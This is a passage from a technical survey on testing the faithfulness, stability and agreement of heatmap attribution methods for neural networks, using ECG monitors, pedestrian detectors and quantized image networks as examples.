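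Turbé and colleagues make a third repair. They corrupt random parts of the training signals and later test the attributions with the same kind of corruption, so the test signals resemble ones the network was trained on. They check that removing the top-ranked moments changes the output a lot and that removing the bottom-ranked ones changes it little. They applied this to six attribution methods and three types of network, using ECGs, a public benchmark called FordA and a synthetic dataset. The design is good, but it only works for a network trained this way, so an investigator cannot use it on a monitor that is already on sale.

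Their opening example shows why such a test is needed: four methods gave markedly different heatmaps for one network's reading of one ECG. An average score may not be enough to choose between methods, because a good average can hide recordings on which a method fails. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore recommends looking at how the drops in output are spread across recordings.

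The repaired and unrepaired tests often disagree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion ranked attribution methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that outscored leading methods on existing measures. A good result on one of these tests is therefore fairly weak evidence of faithfulness, especially if the developer chose the test.

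### Planting the answer in the data

Researchers can come closer to knowing which parts of the input a network used if they make the data themselves. Turbé and colleagues created synthetic signals in which they know which stretches determine the label, and a network has to combine at least two features to predict it correctly.

The network may not have used everything that determines the label. Turbé and colleagues criticize an earlier synthetic dataset on this ground, since its users had to assume that the network relied on all the planted information and nothing else. Suppose every AF recording in an artificial dataset has both an irregular rhythm and missing P waves. A network can then reach perfect accuracy from the rhythm alone. A faithful heatmap would mark only the rhythm, and the answer key would penalize it for not marking the absence of P waves. A planted feature therefore belongs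 in the answer key only if the network cannot classify the recordings correctly without it.

### Scrambling the network

A more modest test checks whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replace the trained weights with random numbers, either in all layers at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compare the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they train a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both cases, the heatmaps should differ greatly.

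When tested, many attribution methods did not show what the network used. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar heatmaps whether the network had been trained on real or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that gives sharper pictures, among the methods whose heatmaps did not depend on the network's weights.

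Passing the test is much weaker evidence for an attribution method than failing is against it. Adebayo and colleagues use the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ as an illustration, and its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. A faulty program that reported $(w_2, w_1)$ would pass because its output changes whenever the weights do, but it would always assign each input the other's weight.

Even a failure may depend on the images. When the image is a handwritten digit on a black background, the heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may look alike simply because both highlight the digit's strokes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. The heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the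 plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the earlier result was at least partly due to the task.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the original tests to detectors. These tests can rule out a bad method with little effort before anyone studies its heatmaps, provided that the test images contain more than one thing to highlight.

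### What complete attributions leave open

These tests all examine particular heatmaps, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Two properties define the family. Completeness, described earlier, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

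The theorem concerns questions about what a model does near one input, such as whether the AF score would rise if the patient's rhythm were slightly more irregular. A model with a single input is enough to see the difficulty. Let $x$ be the irregularity, with a baseline of 0 and a patient at 0.5. Completeness alone then fixes the attribution at $f(0.5) - f(0)$, which depends only on the two end points. Here are four possible models:

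| Model | Attribution at 0.5 | Effect of slightly more irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, $f = 0.8x$ | 0.4 | Score rises |
| Rises from 0 to 0.6 at $x = 0.4$, then falls by 2 per unit | 0.4 | Score falls |
| Rises from 0 to 0.4 at $x = 0.4$, then stays level | 0.4 | No change |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.2 at $x = 0.25$, then climbs by 0.8 per unit | 0 | Score rises |

A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. A doctor reading a heatmap could easily make either inference.

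Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features under two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or a set of training examples does. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way inside the neighbourhood and vary freely outside it, as ordinary neural networks are. Then, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. The proof constructs models that behave differently despite having identical attributions, much as Shakhovska and colleagues constructed models with the same test results but different sensitivities.

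Suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, for example "ignores this feature" and "responds to it". Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer in the worst case among models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then, for every rule that uses only the feature's attribution,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

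A coin toss is right half the time when the network responds to a feature and half the time when it doesn't, so the two rates add up to one. Always answering "responds to it" also gives a total of one, because that answer is always right in the first case and never right in the second. No rule based on these attributions can guarantee a higher total.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the attributions of trained networks mislead people. They may be a good guide if a network happens to be nearly linear. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases from each. For each case, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attribution could predict which direction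 would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both questions and these methods are local. On images, every method was close to guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, so this result is less damaging for people, who look at regions of a heatmap, but it is still poor for scores that software computes pixel by pixel.

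### Asking the network directly

The theorem does not rule out answering such questions without attributions. For a small enough change to a feature, the plain gradient is reliable because it measures how the output responds to such a change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply changing the feature many times and rerunning the network each time.

They prove how well this works for detecting whether a network responds to a feature. Let $\delta$ be how far the feature may move, $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that counts, and $L$ the steepest slope that the network can have. With $n$ random trials, the tester never accuses a network that ignores the feature, and catches one that responds to it with probability at least

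$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each trial has a 40% chance of exposing the response, and five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials needed rises very quickly when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, would need roughly 20,000 trials. At the same rate, thirty pixels would need about two trillion.

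In practice, an engineer avoids this by testing features larger than a pixel. To find out whether a pedestrian detector relies on the painted crossing, she can replace the crossing with plain asphalt in a few hundred frames and compare the pedestrian scores. The edits have to look realistic, or they cause the same problem as grey patches. She also has to think of testing the crossing first, and a heatmap may suggest it.

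### Heart recordings

Much of the work on ECG attributions compares them with what cardiologists look for. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) summarizes several of these comparisons, including one in which SHAP and LIME agreed strongly with features that cardiologists had defined. That agreement supports the plausibility of the attributions. It would be evidence of their faithfulness only if the networks were already known to use the same features as cardiologists, which is usually what people hope to learn from the heatmap.

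The largest comparison here is also about plausibility, but its results are indirectly relevant to faithfulness. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four networks, each to detect one condition, on a public ECG collection. They applied 13 gradient-based attribution methods to the cases the networks identified correctly. They then averaged the attributions over many heartbeats and measured how much fell in the part of the beat that doctors should inspect according to clinical guidelines.

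For two of the conditions, the part doctors look at is nearly flat. In atrioventricular block, it is the interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the main spike. In ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, it is the ST segment, a low stretch just after the main spike. For right and left bundle branch block, which delay the signal to one side of the heart, doctors look at the shape of the main spike. The table gives the percentage of attribution in the right place for some of the methods. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

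| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Plain gradient | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| LRP | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |

Integrated Gradients and ordinary LRP score very well on the bundle branch blocks but worse than random scores on ischemia. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. This happens because many of them multiply a slope by the height of the signal, or by its distance from a baseline, so tall waves almost always get high scores. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between attribution size and signal height was 0.69. Nearly flat stretches of ECG get low scores for the same reason that the black pixels of a pedestrian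 dressed in black do. The SIGN variant uses only whether the signal is above or below zero, which removes most of the effect.

Gumpfer and colleagues say that they did not test faithfulness. The ischemia network might rely on the tall waves, in which case the 4.6% would be closer to the truth than the 63.8%. Two methods can correctly answer different questions about one network, so their argument that the same network cannot account for both figures is a little hasty. But a cardiologist who reads both heatmaps as "what the network looked at" must be wrong about at least one. The study also includes no condition, such as AF, that doctors diagnose from the rhythm across several beats.

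A direct measurement of faithfulness on ECGs was also hard to interpret, because the score closely followed the predicted risk. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compared two networks for detecting at-risk heartbeats in people with epilepsy, one using colour-coded ECGs and the other monochrome ones. The colour network's explanations seemed more faithful. But with guided backpropagation, their median faithfulness was 0.698 for the at-risk beats the network flagged and −0.092 for those it missed. Across methods, the rank correlation between faithfulness and predicted risk was 0.91 to 0.96.

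The colour network had flagged more of the at-risk beats, 85 of 125 in one set of recordings against 23 for the monochrome network. On the 20 beats that both classified correctly, its advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and reversed for three methods. A likely reason is that a missed beat already has a low risk score, so removing parts of it cannot lower the score much.

### Pedestrian detectors

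Removal tests on detectors have the same weakness. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and gives each pixel a high score if the detection tends to survive when that pixel is visible. The detection's strength combines location and category. In the form that Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, uses, it is

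$$f(x) = \max_{(b,\,s)} \; \text{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s$$

where $b_0$ is the box under explanation, $b$ is any "person" box that the detector returns for the altered image, $s$ is its confidence, and IoU is the overlap of the two boxes, from 0 to 1.

Florez-Zela applied D-RISE to a standard detector, YOLOv8s, on 300 pedestrians from each of two driving video datasets, PIE and JAAD. Each explanation used 2,000 random masks and was repeated with five random seeds. The deletion test then removed pixels from a crop around the person. The table divides the pedestrians into thirds by the detector's confidence, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

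| Collection and confidence | Deletion area (low is good) | Strength before deletion | Area divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.039 | 0.229 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.063 | 0.434 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.161 | 0.742 | 0.22 |

Florez-Zela rejects the conclusion that the explanations are most faithful when the detector is least sure, although the areas are smallest for those detections. A curve that starts at 0.2 has less area to enclose than one that starts at 0.7, however good the heatmap is, and the rank correlation between area and starting strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Most of the trend disappears in the last column, but that column is only a rough correction, and Florez-Zela warns that such ratios become unstable for very weak detections.

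The difference between the two collections is harder to dismiss because it is unlikely to be due to chance. Among detections of similar strength, the area was 0.034 to 0.048 larger in PIE across the middle of the range. The same detector and explanation method thus seem to give less faithful heatmaps on one set of streets than on another. Florez-Zela concludes that engineers should validate explanations separately for each setting in which the car will drive before they cite any heatmap in a safety case.

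D-RISE also did far better than EigenCAM, a faster method that summarizes the activity of an inner layer, with an average area of 0.112 against 0.350. This comparison somewhat favours D-RISE, because D-RISE computes its scores by hiding pixels and the test also hides pixels. The test is also rather coarse. The person fills about a ninth of the crop, and the test removes up to half of the crop according to the paper's text, or 30% according to its list of settings. Either is enough to erase the whole person, so a heatmap that only filled in the pedestrian's outline would probably do well without showing whether the detector had responded to the legs, the head or the shadow.

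The study could include only people whom the detector had found, because without a detection there is no heatmap to test for faithfulness. Florez-Zela set the confidence threshold at only 0.001 to include pedestrians whom a car with a normal threshold would ignore. Even so, for 27% of the 6,000 pedestrians sampled from PIE and 21% of those from JAAD, the detector returned no box that matched the person well enough.

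## Whether explanations stay the same when nothing relevant changes

A heatmap can be faithful for one recording and look quite different for the next, even if the patient's heart activity hasn't changed. This matters most for devices that run continuously. A patch that analyses ten seconds of ECG and starts a new window every second produces 86,400 windows a day, and neighbouring windows share nine-tenths of their signal. A cardiologist who looks at heatmaps for three of them has to assume that those for the neighbouring windows would highlight the same part of the signal. A safety engineer who cites fifty heatmaps makes the same assumption about the frames she didn't inspect.

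Several ordinary events can break that assumption. Electrodes and camera sensors add noise, a device may record nearly the same quantity on two channels, and manufacturers retrain their networks and send out updates. (The next section covers another such event, shrinking a network to fit a small device.) LIME, Kernel SHAP and D-RISE can produce different scores on two runs even when nothing changes, because they sample randomly. It makes sense to measure this variation first, by running the method twice, because it adds to the differences from every other cause.

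The tester also has to correct for movement in the input before comparing heatmaps. If a window starts one second later in an ECG recorded at 250 samples a second, every heartbeat moves 250 samples to the left. A heatmap that tracks the P waves perfectly will then look unstable in a sample-by-sample comparison unless the tester first shifts it back. A pedestrian who moves across the frame requires a similar correction.

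### When an explanation ought to change

An explanation should change when the model's output changes, even if the input barely does. If a detector's confidence in the same pedestrian drops from 0.9 to 0.2 between two almost identical frames, an unchanged heatmap would hide a fault in the detector.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn this into a theorem. Let $E(x)$ be the list of attribution scores for input $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two such lists. They require the explanation to move whenever the output does, so that for some $c > 0$ and all nearby inputs

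$$d\big(E(x), E(x')\big) \ge c\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

If arbitrarily small changes in the input can make the model's output jump by some fixed amount $\eta$, any explanation that meets the requirement must jump by at least $c\eta$, so it cannot be stable. The requirement is much weaker than faithfulness as defined earlier, since a program that only printed the model's output would satisfy it.

The reverse also happens. The small AF model from earlier, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, is perfectly well behaved, but one of its explanations is not. Suppose that the irregularity of the rhythm rises from 0.49 to 0.51 between two windows while the P-wave sign stays at 0.50:

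| | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
| AF score | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (0.490, 0.500) | (0.505, 0.495) |

The gradient drops to zero because the score has just levelled off. This is the correct slope, but a cardiologist would see all the colour vanish from the heatmap although the patient and the alarm had hardly changed. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from the baseline, so its explanation barely changes.

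A tester needs to record the change in the output alongside the change in the explanation. If the output jumped, she should investigate the model first, but if it held steady, the explanation is more likely at fault. That second inference is uncertain after a software update, because the new version may give the same outputs while being sensitive to different things, like the pair of models that Shakhovska and colleagues constructed.

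### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues propose a single scale for all of these tests. Let $\tau$ be a small change that should not matter, drawn at random from some family of changes. The explanation drift is the average distance between the explanations before and after, and the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[d\big(E(x), E(\tau(x))\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

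An explanation that doesn't drift has an index of 1. A drift of 1 gives an index of 0.5, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. The index has five variants, each for a different kind of change.

| Variant | What changes | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| ERI-S | Someone adds a little random noise to the input | Explanations with and without the noise |
| ERI-R | One feature becomes a near-copy of another | Explanations with and without the copy |
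| ERI-M | The developer trains the model further, or again from a new random start | Explanations from successive versions |
| ERI-D | The mix of inputs shifts, for example with the season | The average explanation before and after |
| ERI-T | Time passes | Each window's explanation with the next one's |

For ERI-R, the near-copy of feature $x_i$ is $x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $x_j$ becomes an exact duplicate of $x_i$. ERI-D compares only averages, so it can miss large changes in opposite directions for different patients.

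The index measures typical changes, not the worst possible one. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and a test with random noise is unlikely to detect the manipulation.

An index of 0.5 means little unless the tester reports the distance measure she used. If one method's scores are ten times larger than another's, a plain distance makes its drift ten times larger too, so a drift of 0.1 becomes 1 and the index falls from 0.91 to 0.50. Sengupta and colleagues tried three distance measures, and the explanation methods ranked in nearly the same order under all three, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. That supports comparisons within one study, but an acceptance threshold would need a fixed distance measure and way of scaling the scores.

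### The benchmark on brain signals and movement

Sengupta and colleagues applied four of the variants, all except ERI-D, to several explanation methods, using EEG recordings of brain activity and motion-sensor data from people walking, sitting and standing. They used small two-layer networks for both datasets and averaged the results over ten random starts. The next table gives some of the published drifts, with the index each implies in brackets. The SHAP scores come from DeepSHAP, a faster approximation, and the random scores are a control.

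| Method and data | Noise | Duplicated feature | Time | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, EEG | 0.9968 (0.50) | 0.9709 (0.51) | 0.0236 (0.98) | 0.6824 (0.59) |
| Integrated Gradients, movement | 0.9966 (0.50) | 0.9964 (0.50) | 0.0034 (1.00) | 0.3227 (0.76) |
| SHAP, EEG | 0.9488 (0.51) | 0.9143 (0.52) | 0.0121 (0.99) | 0.8412 (0.54) |
| SHAP, movement | 0.7551 (0.57) | 0.7647 (0.57) | 0.0114 (0.99) | −0.2885 (1.41) |
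| Random scores, EEG | 7.0658 (0.12) | 7.0906 (0.12) | 0.0042 (1.00) | 0.6016 (0.62) |
| Random scores, movement | 32.5557 (0.03) | 31.7898 (0.03) | 0.0021 (1.00) | 0.4313 (0.70) |

Taken at face value, the results show that Integrated Gradients does badly under noise on EEG, with an index of about 0.50, but very well over time, where Sengupta and colleagues report 0.9769. If so, a clinician could trust its explanations to change smoothly from one window to the next, but not to stay stable when a loose electrode adds noise.

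But these numbers cannot all be drifts. A distance is never negative, yet the drift of SHAP under model updates is −0.2885, which implies an index of 1.41 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The random scores used as a control should also change completely from window to window, but they drift less over time than Integrated Gradients scores on both datasets.

In their appendices, Sengupta and colleagues treat many of the same numbers as reliability scores, for which higher is better. They report the 0.9968 there as an ERI-S of about 0.997 and call Integrated Gradients robust to noise. They also describe ERI-M as a cosine similarity between the attributions of successive versions, which would explain the negative entry, since cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

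The time column would make more sense as similarities too, because two sets of random scores should have a similarity near zero. The 0.0236 would then mean that Integrated Gradients explanations of successive EEG windows have almost nothing in common. The method would be robust to noise but unstable over time, the reverse of the first reading. However, this reading doesn't explain why the appendix on EEG gives a temporal score of about 0.975. A device maker therefore cannot tell from the published benchmark whether Integrated Gradients is stable on either kind of signal.

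### What a high index can prove

Even with a corrected table, an explanation could easily get a high index without being useful. One that gives the same scores for every input has no drift, so its index is 1, the maximum. Sengupta and colleagues included such an explanation when they compared stability with usefulness. They measured usefulness by how well the top-ranked features predict the outcome, using $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The constant explanation had an ERI-T of 1.00 and an $R^2$ of about 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave an ERI-T of 0.21 but an $R^2$ of 0.87.

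They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. However, the most useful explanation in their comparison was also the least stable, which makes it doubtful that reliability is necessary.

ERI-T can give an explanation a lower score for correctly responding to a change. In 100 consecutive windows where AF begins halfway through, a good heatmap might drift by 0.01 at each of the 98 uneventful steps and by 1 at the onset, when its colour moves to the missing P waves. Its average drift would be 0.02 and its index 0.980. A heatmap that missed the onset and drifted by 0.01 at every step would score higher, at 0.990.

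When channels are duplicated, it is unclear what a stable explanation should look like. Suppose a model's score is $0.8x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and both inputs are 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros then gives attributions of 0.8 and 0.5. The maker adds a second sensor that measures the same thing as the first, and the new model gives each of the two a weight of 0.4. The attributions become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, so $x_2$ now ranks first, although the patient and the model's output are the same. When Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one axis of a motion sensor, they found this kind of split, with Integrated Gradients giving 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy.

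Adding the copy's score to the original's gives the right total, so the split is harmless if the software groups related channels before it displays the scores. But the main definition of ERI-R discards the copy's score instead of adding it, so in the example it would compare 0.4 with 0.8 and count the difference as drift.

The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR), which Sengupta and colleagues developed themselves, does best in the benchmark. MCIR scores each feature by how much information it adds beyond the features most correlated with it. Its drift is exactly zero in every column, but Sengupta and colleagues state that this is true by construction, so the zeros are not experimental findings.

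The zeros are also hard to reconcile with the method's formula. An input and its exact copy each add no information beyond the other, so the formula gives both a score of zero. Two identical ECG channels would therefore both appear irrelevant, even if the network relied only on them. Removing one would give the other a positive score again, which is the kind of drift ERI-R is supposed to detect.

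An experiment by Sengupta and colleagues on small photographs shows the difference between stability and faithfulness more directly. Integrated Gradients had an index of 0.99 under noise, 0.99 across versions of the model and 0.81 for redundancy. Yet its heatmaps mostly traced edges, and the model's output did not fall steadily as they deleted the pixels the method ranked highest. They accept that the method may be reliable here without being accurate.

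Stability tests are therefore most useful for rejecting explanations. If the heatmaps change when the input and output don't, an engineer can't treat fifty of them as representative of the rest. If the heatmaps stay the same, she can generalize from the fifty, but the method may be making the same mistake every time. To guard against heatmaps that stay the same whatever the input, she can also make a change that matters, such as replacing a normal stretch of ECG with one in AF, and check that the heatmap changes.

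### Different methods on the same case

Explanations can also change when only the explanation method changes. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies who use attribution methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because the methods use different scales. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, the order of those features, and whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

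Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The simple measure can overstate how much the methods agree when there are few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, one of their datasets, which has only seven. Two lists of five from seven must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71.

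Even on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling-based methods until their scores settled, or with far more samples than usual, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

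On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline. Because the methods within each pair calculate similar things, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. On ECGs, both methods in the second pair would tend to neglect the flat stretches that Gumpfer and colleagues worried about.

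On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with each other. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Scoring larger units probably increases agreement, which is a reason to pool ECG scores into bins. But LIME and Kernel SHAP also work in much the same way, so the experiment cannot show how much of their agreement came from scoring patches.

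Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. None of these experiments used medical signals or driving scenes.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, tested whether explanations agreed, using records from Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, and the other predicted whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers used SHAP to explain boosted trees, and both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers, to explain a neural network. They trained each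 model five times.

| Explanations agreed on | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| The top feature | 84% | 55% |
| The top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| The top three | under 3% | not given |

For a deteriorating patient, every method would usually give a clinician the same top feature, but the top three would nearly always depend on the method. Similarly, after retraining, the SHAP scores for deterioration agreed on whether the top feature raised or lowered the risk in 99% of cases, but in only 58% across all features.

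The table overstates how much the explanation methods disagree, because trees and a neural network may actually rely on different measurements. Some disagreements are also harmless. Brankovic and colleagues point out that oxygen saturation and oxygen flow are closely related, so if one explanation lists saturation and another lists flow, both may describe the same problem.

The 84% agreement is questionable. An administrative feature, such as length of stay, ranked first in 37% of the tree explanations but in only 2.7% of those from deep Taylor decomposition. If these were the same patients, the two methods must have disagreed on the top feature in at least 34% of cases. The figures are consistent only if they describe different groups of patients.

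Brankovic and colleagues also compared the top feature with the measurement that later set off the alert. The two matched in 48% of cases for the trees, 69% for the network with SHAP, and 73% for the network with deep Taylor decomposition. This comparison is a sensible way to choose between explanations if the aim is to tell a nurse what to watch. But it doesn't show which explanation is faithful, because a model can predict a fall in oxygen from something other than oxygen readings.

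They take disagreement between methods to mean that at least some of the explanations are incorrect, but the attributions for the small AF model differed and were still correct. Disagreement still causes trouble in practice, because a clinician is rarely told which question the heatmap on her screen answers. If she can switch between methods until one supports her view, the explanation no longer acts as a check on her judgement.

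*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This could spare users some confusion. However, it changes the model, so it cannot show which explanation of the original model was right.

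## What compression and edge hardware do to explanations

The network on a watch or in a car is usually a compressed copy of the one its developers trained. Running it on the device, known as edge deployment, keeps a monitor working when the connection to a server fails, but the device has little memory and a watch has a small battery. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) warned that compression affects a network's explanations, even though, like retraining, it is supposed to make no difference to the person who relies on the network. The usual compression methods are designed to preserve a network's predictions but do nothing to preserve its attributions.

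### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight $w$ with a whole number $q$. A group of weights shares one scale factor $s$, which converts the whole numbers back. With $b$ bits, a simple version is

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

In this scheme, INT8 weights run from −127 to 127 and take up a quarter of the memory of 32-bit floating-point (fp32) weights. INT4 weights run from −7 to 7 and take up an eighth.

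An example model multiplies four inputs by the weights below and adds the results. When every input is 1, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each input an attribution equal to its weight.

| Version | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.700 | −0.280 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| INT8 | 0.700 | −0.281 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 0.502 |
| INT4 | 0.700 | −0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

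The INT4 model gives the same output as the original because its rounding errors happen to cancel in the sum, but the individual attributions change. The third input's attribution rises by two-thirds, and the fourth's falls to zero. These attributions are correct for the INT4 model, which does not use the fourth input.

In practice, rounding errors often cancel because developers choose the rounding to make them cancel. One method picks the quantized weights for each unit to keep its layer's output as close as possible to the original. This helps accuracy but doesn't directly limit how much the slopes change.

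Slopes can also change abruptly in a deep network. A ReLU unit that receives 0.01 outputs 0.01, with a slope of 1. If rounding lowers its input to −0.01, it outputs 0, with a slope of 0. The output has changed by only 0.01, but the unit no longer contributes to the gradient.

### Five image networks before and after

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured the effect in five common image networks, using the rounding method just described. The networks had to distinguish pizza from steak in one set of 1,250 photographs, and bikes from bicycles in a Bangladeshi set of 1,000. The researchers quantized the trained networks to INT8 and INT4 without retraining them, computed Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps for every version, and compared the heatmaps in three ways:

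- Correlation is 1 if the scores in two heatmaps rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Doubling every score in one heatmap does not change it.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average, the contrast and the local pattern of two heatmaps, and is 1 if they are identical.
- Top-20% overlap keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels in each heatmap, then divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

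Two random heatmaps would have a top-20% overlap of about 0.11, since 4% of pixels would be in both top-20% sets and 36% in at least one. Structural similarity followed the correlation closely in these results, so the table omits it.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation with fp32, INT8 / INT4 | LIME correlation with fp32, INT8 / INT4 | LIME top-20% overlap with fp32, INT8 / INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 / 0.975 | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.799 / 0.780 |
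| VGG19 | 0.982 / 0.958 | 0.963 / 0.831 | 0.692 / 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 / 0.715 | 0.825 / 0.556 | 0.432 / 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.384 / 0.284 | 0.168 / 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 / 0.593 | 0.228 / 0.109 | 0.143 / 0.128 |

The effect of compression depends heavily on the network. DenseNet161 kept nearly the same heatmaps even at INT4. For EfficientNet-B0 at INT8, the fifth of the image that LIME ranked most important overlapped only slightly more than chance with the fifth it ranked most important for the uncompressed network. Unfortunately, developers favour MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 for small devices.

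Even a high average correlation can hide bad cases. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlation at INT8 averaged 0.977 with a standard deviation of 0.147, which is large for a number that cannot exceed 1. These figures would result, for example, if about one image in 40 had a heatmap almost unrelated to the original and all the others matched perfectly. An engineer who compares a dozen pairs of heatmaps would probably miss such images.

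LIME's sampling noise makes its figures harder to interpret. If two LIME runs on the unquantized EfficientNet-B0 had a correlation of only 0.25, a value of 0.228 after quantization would be weak evidence that quantization changed the explanations. Rabbi and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their DenseNet161 results show that LIME can be very consistent under their settings, but it may be noisier on a network whose output changes little when patches are hidden. Grad-CAM involves no sampling, so quantization must have caused EfficientNet-B0's drop to 0.670.

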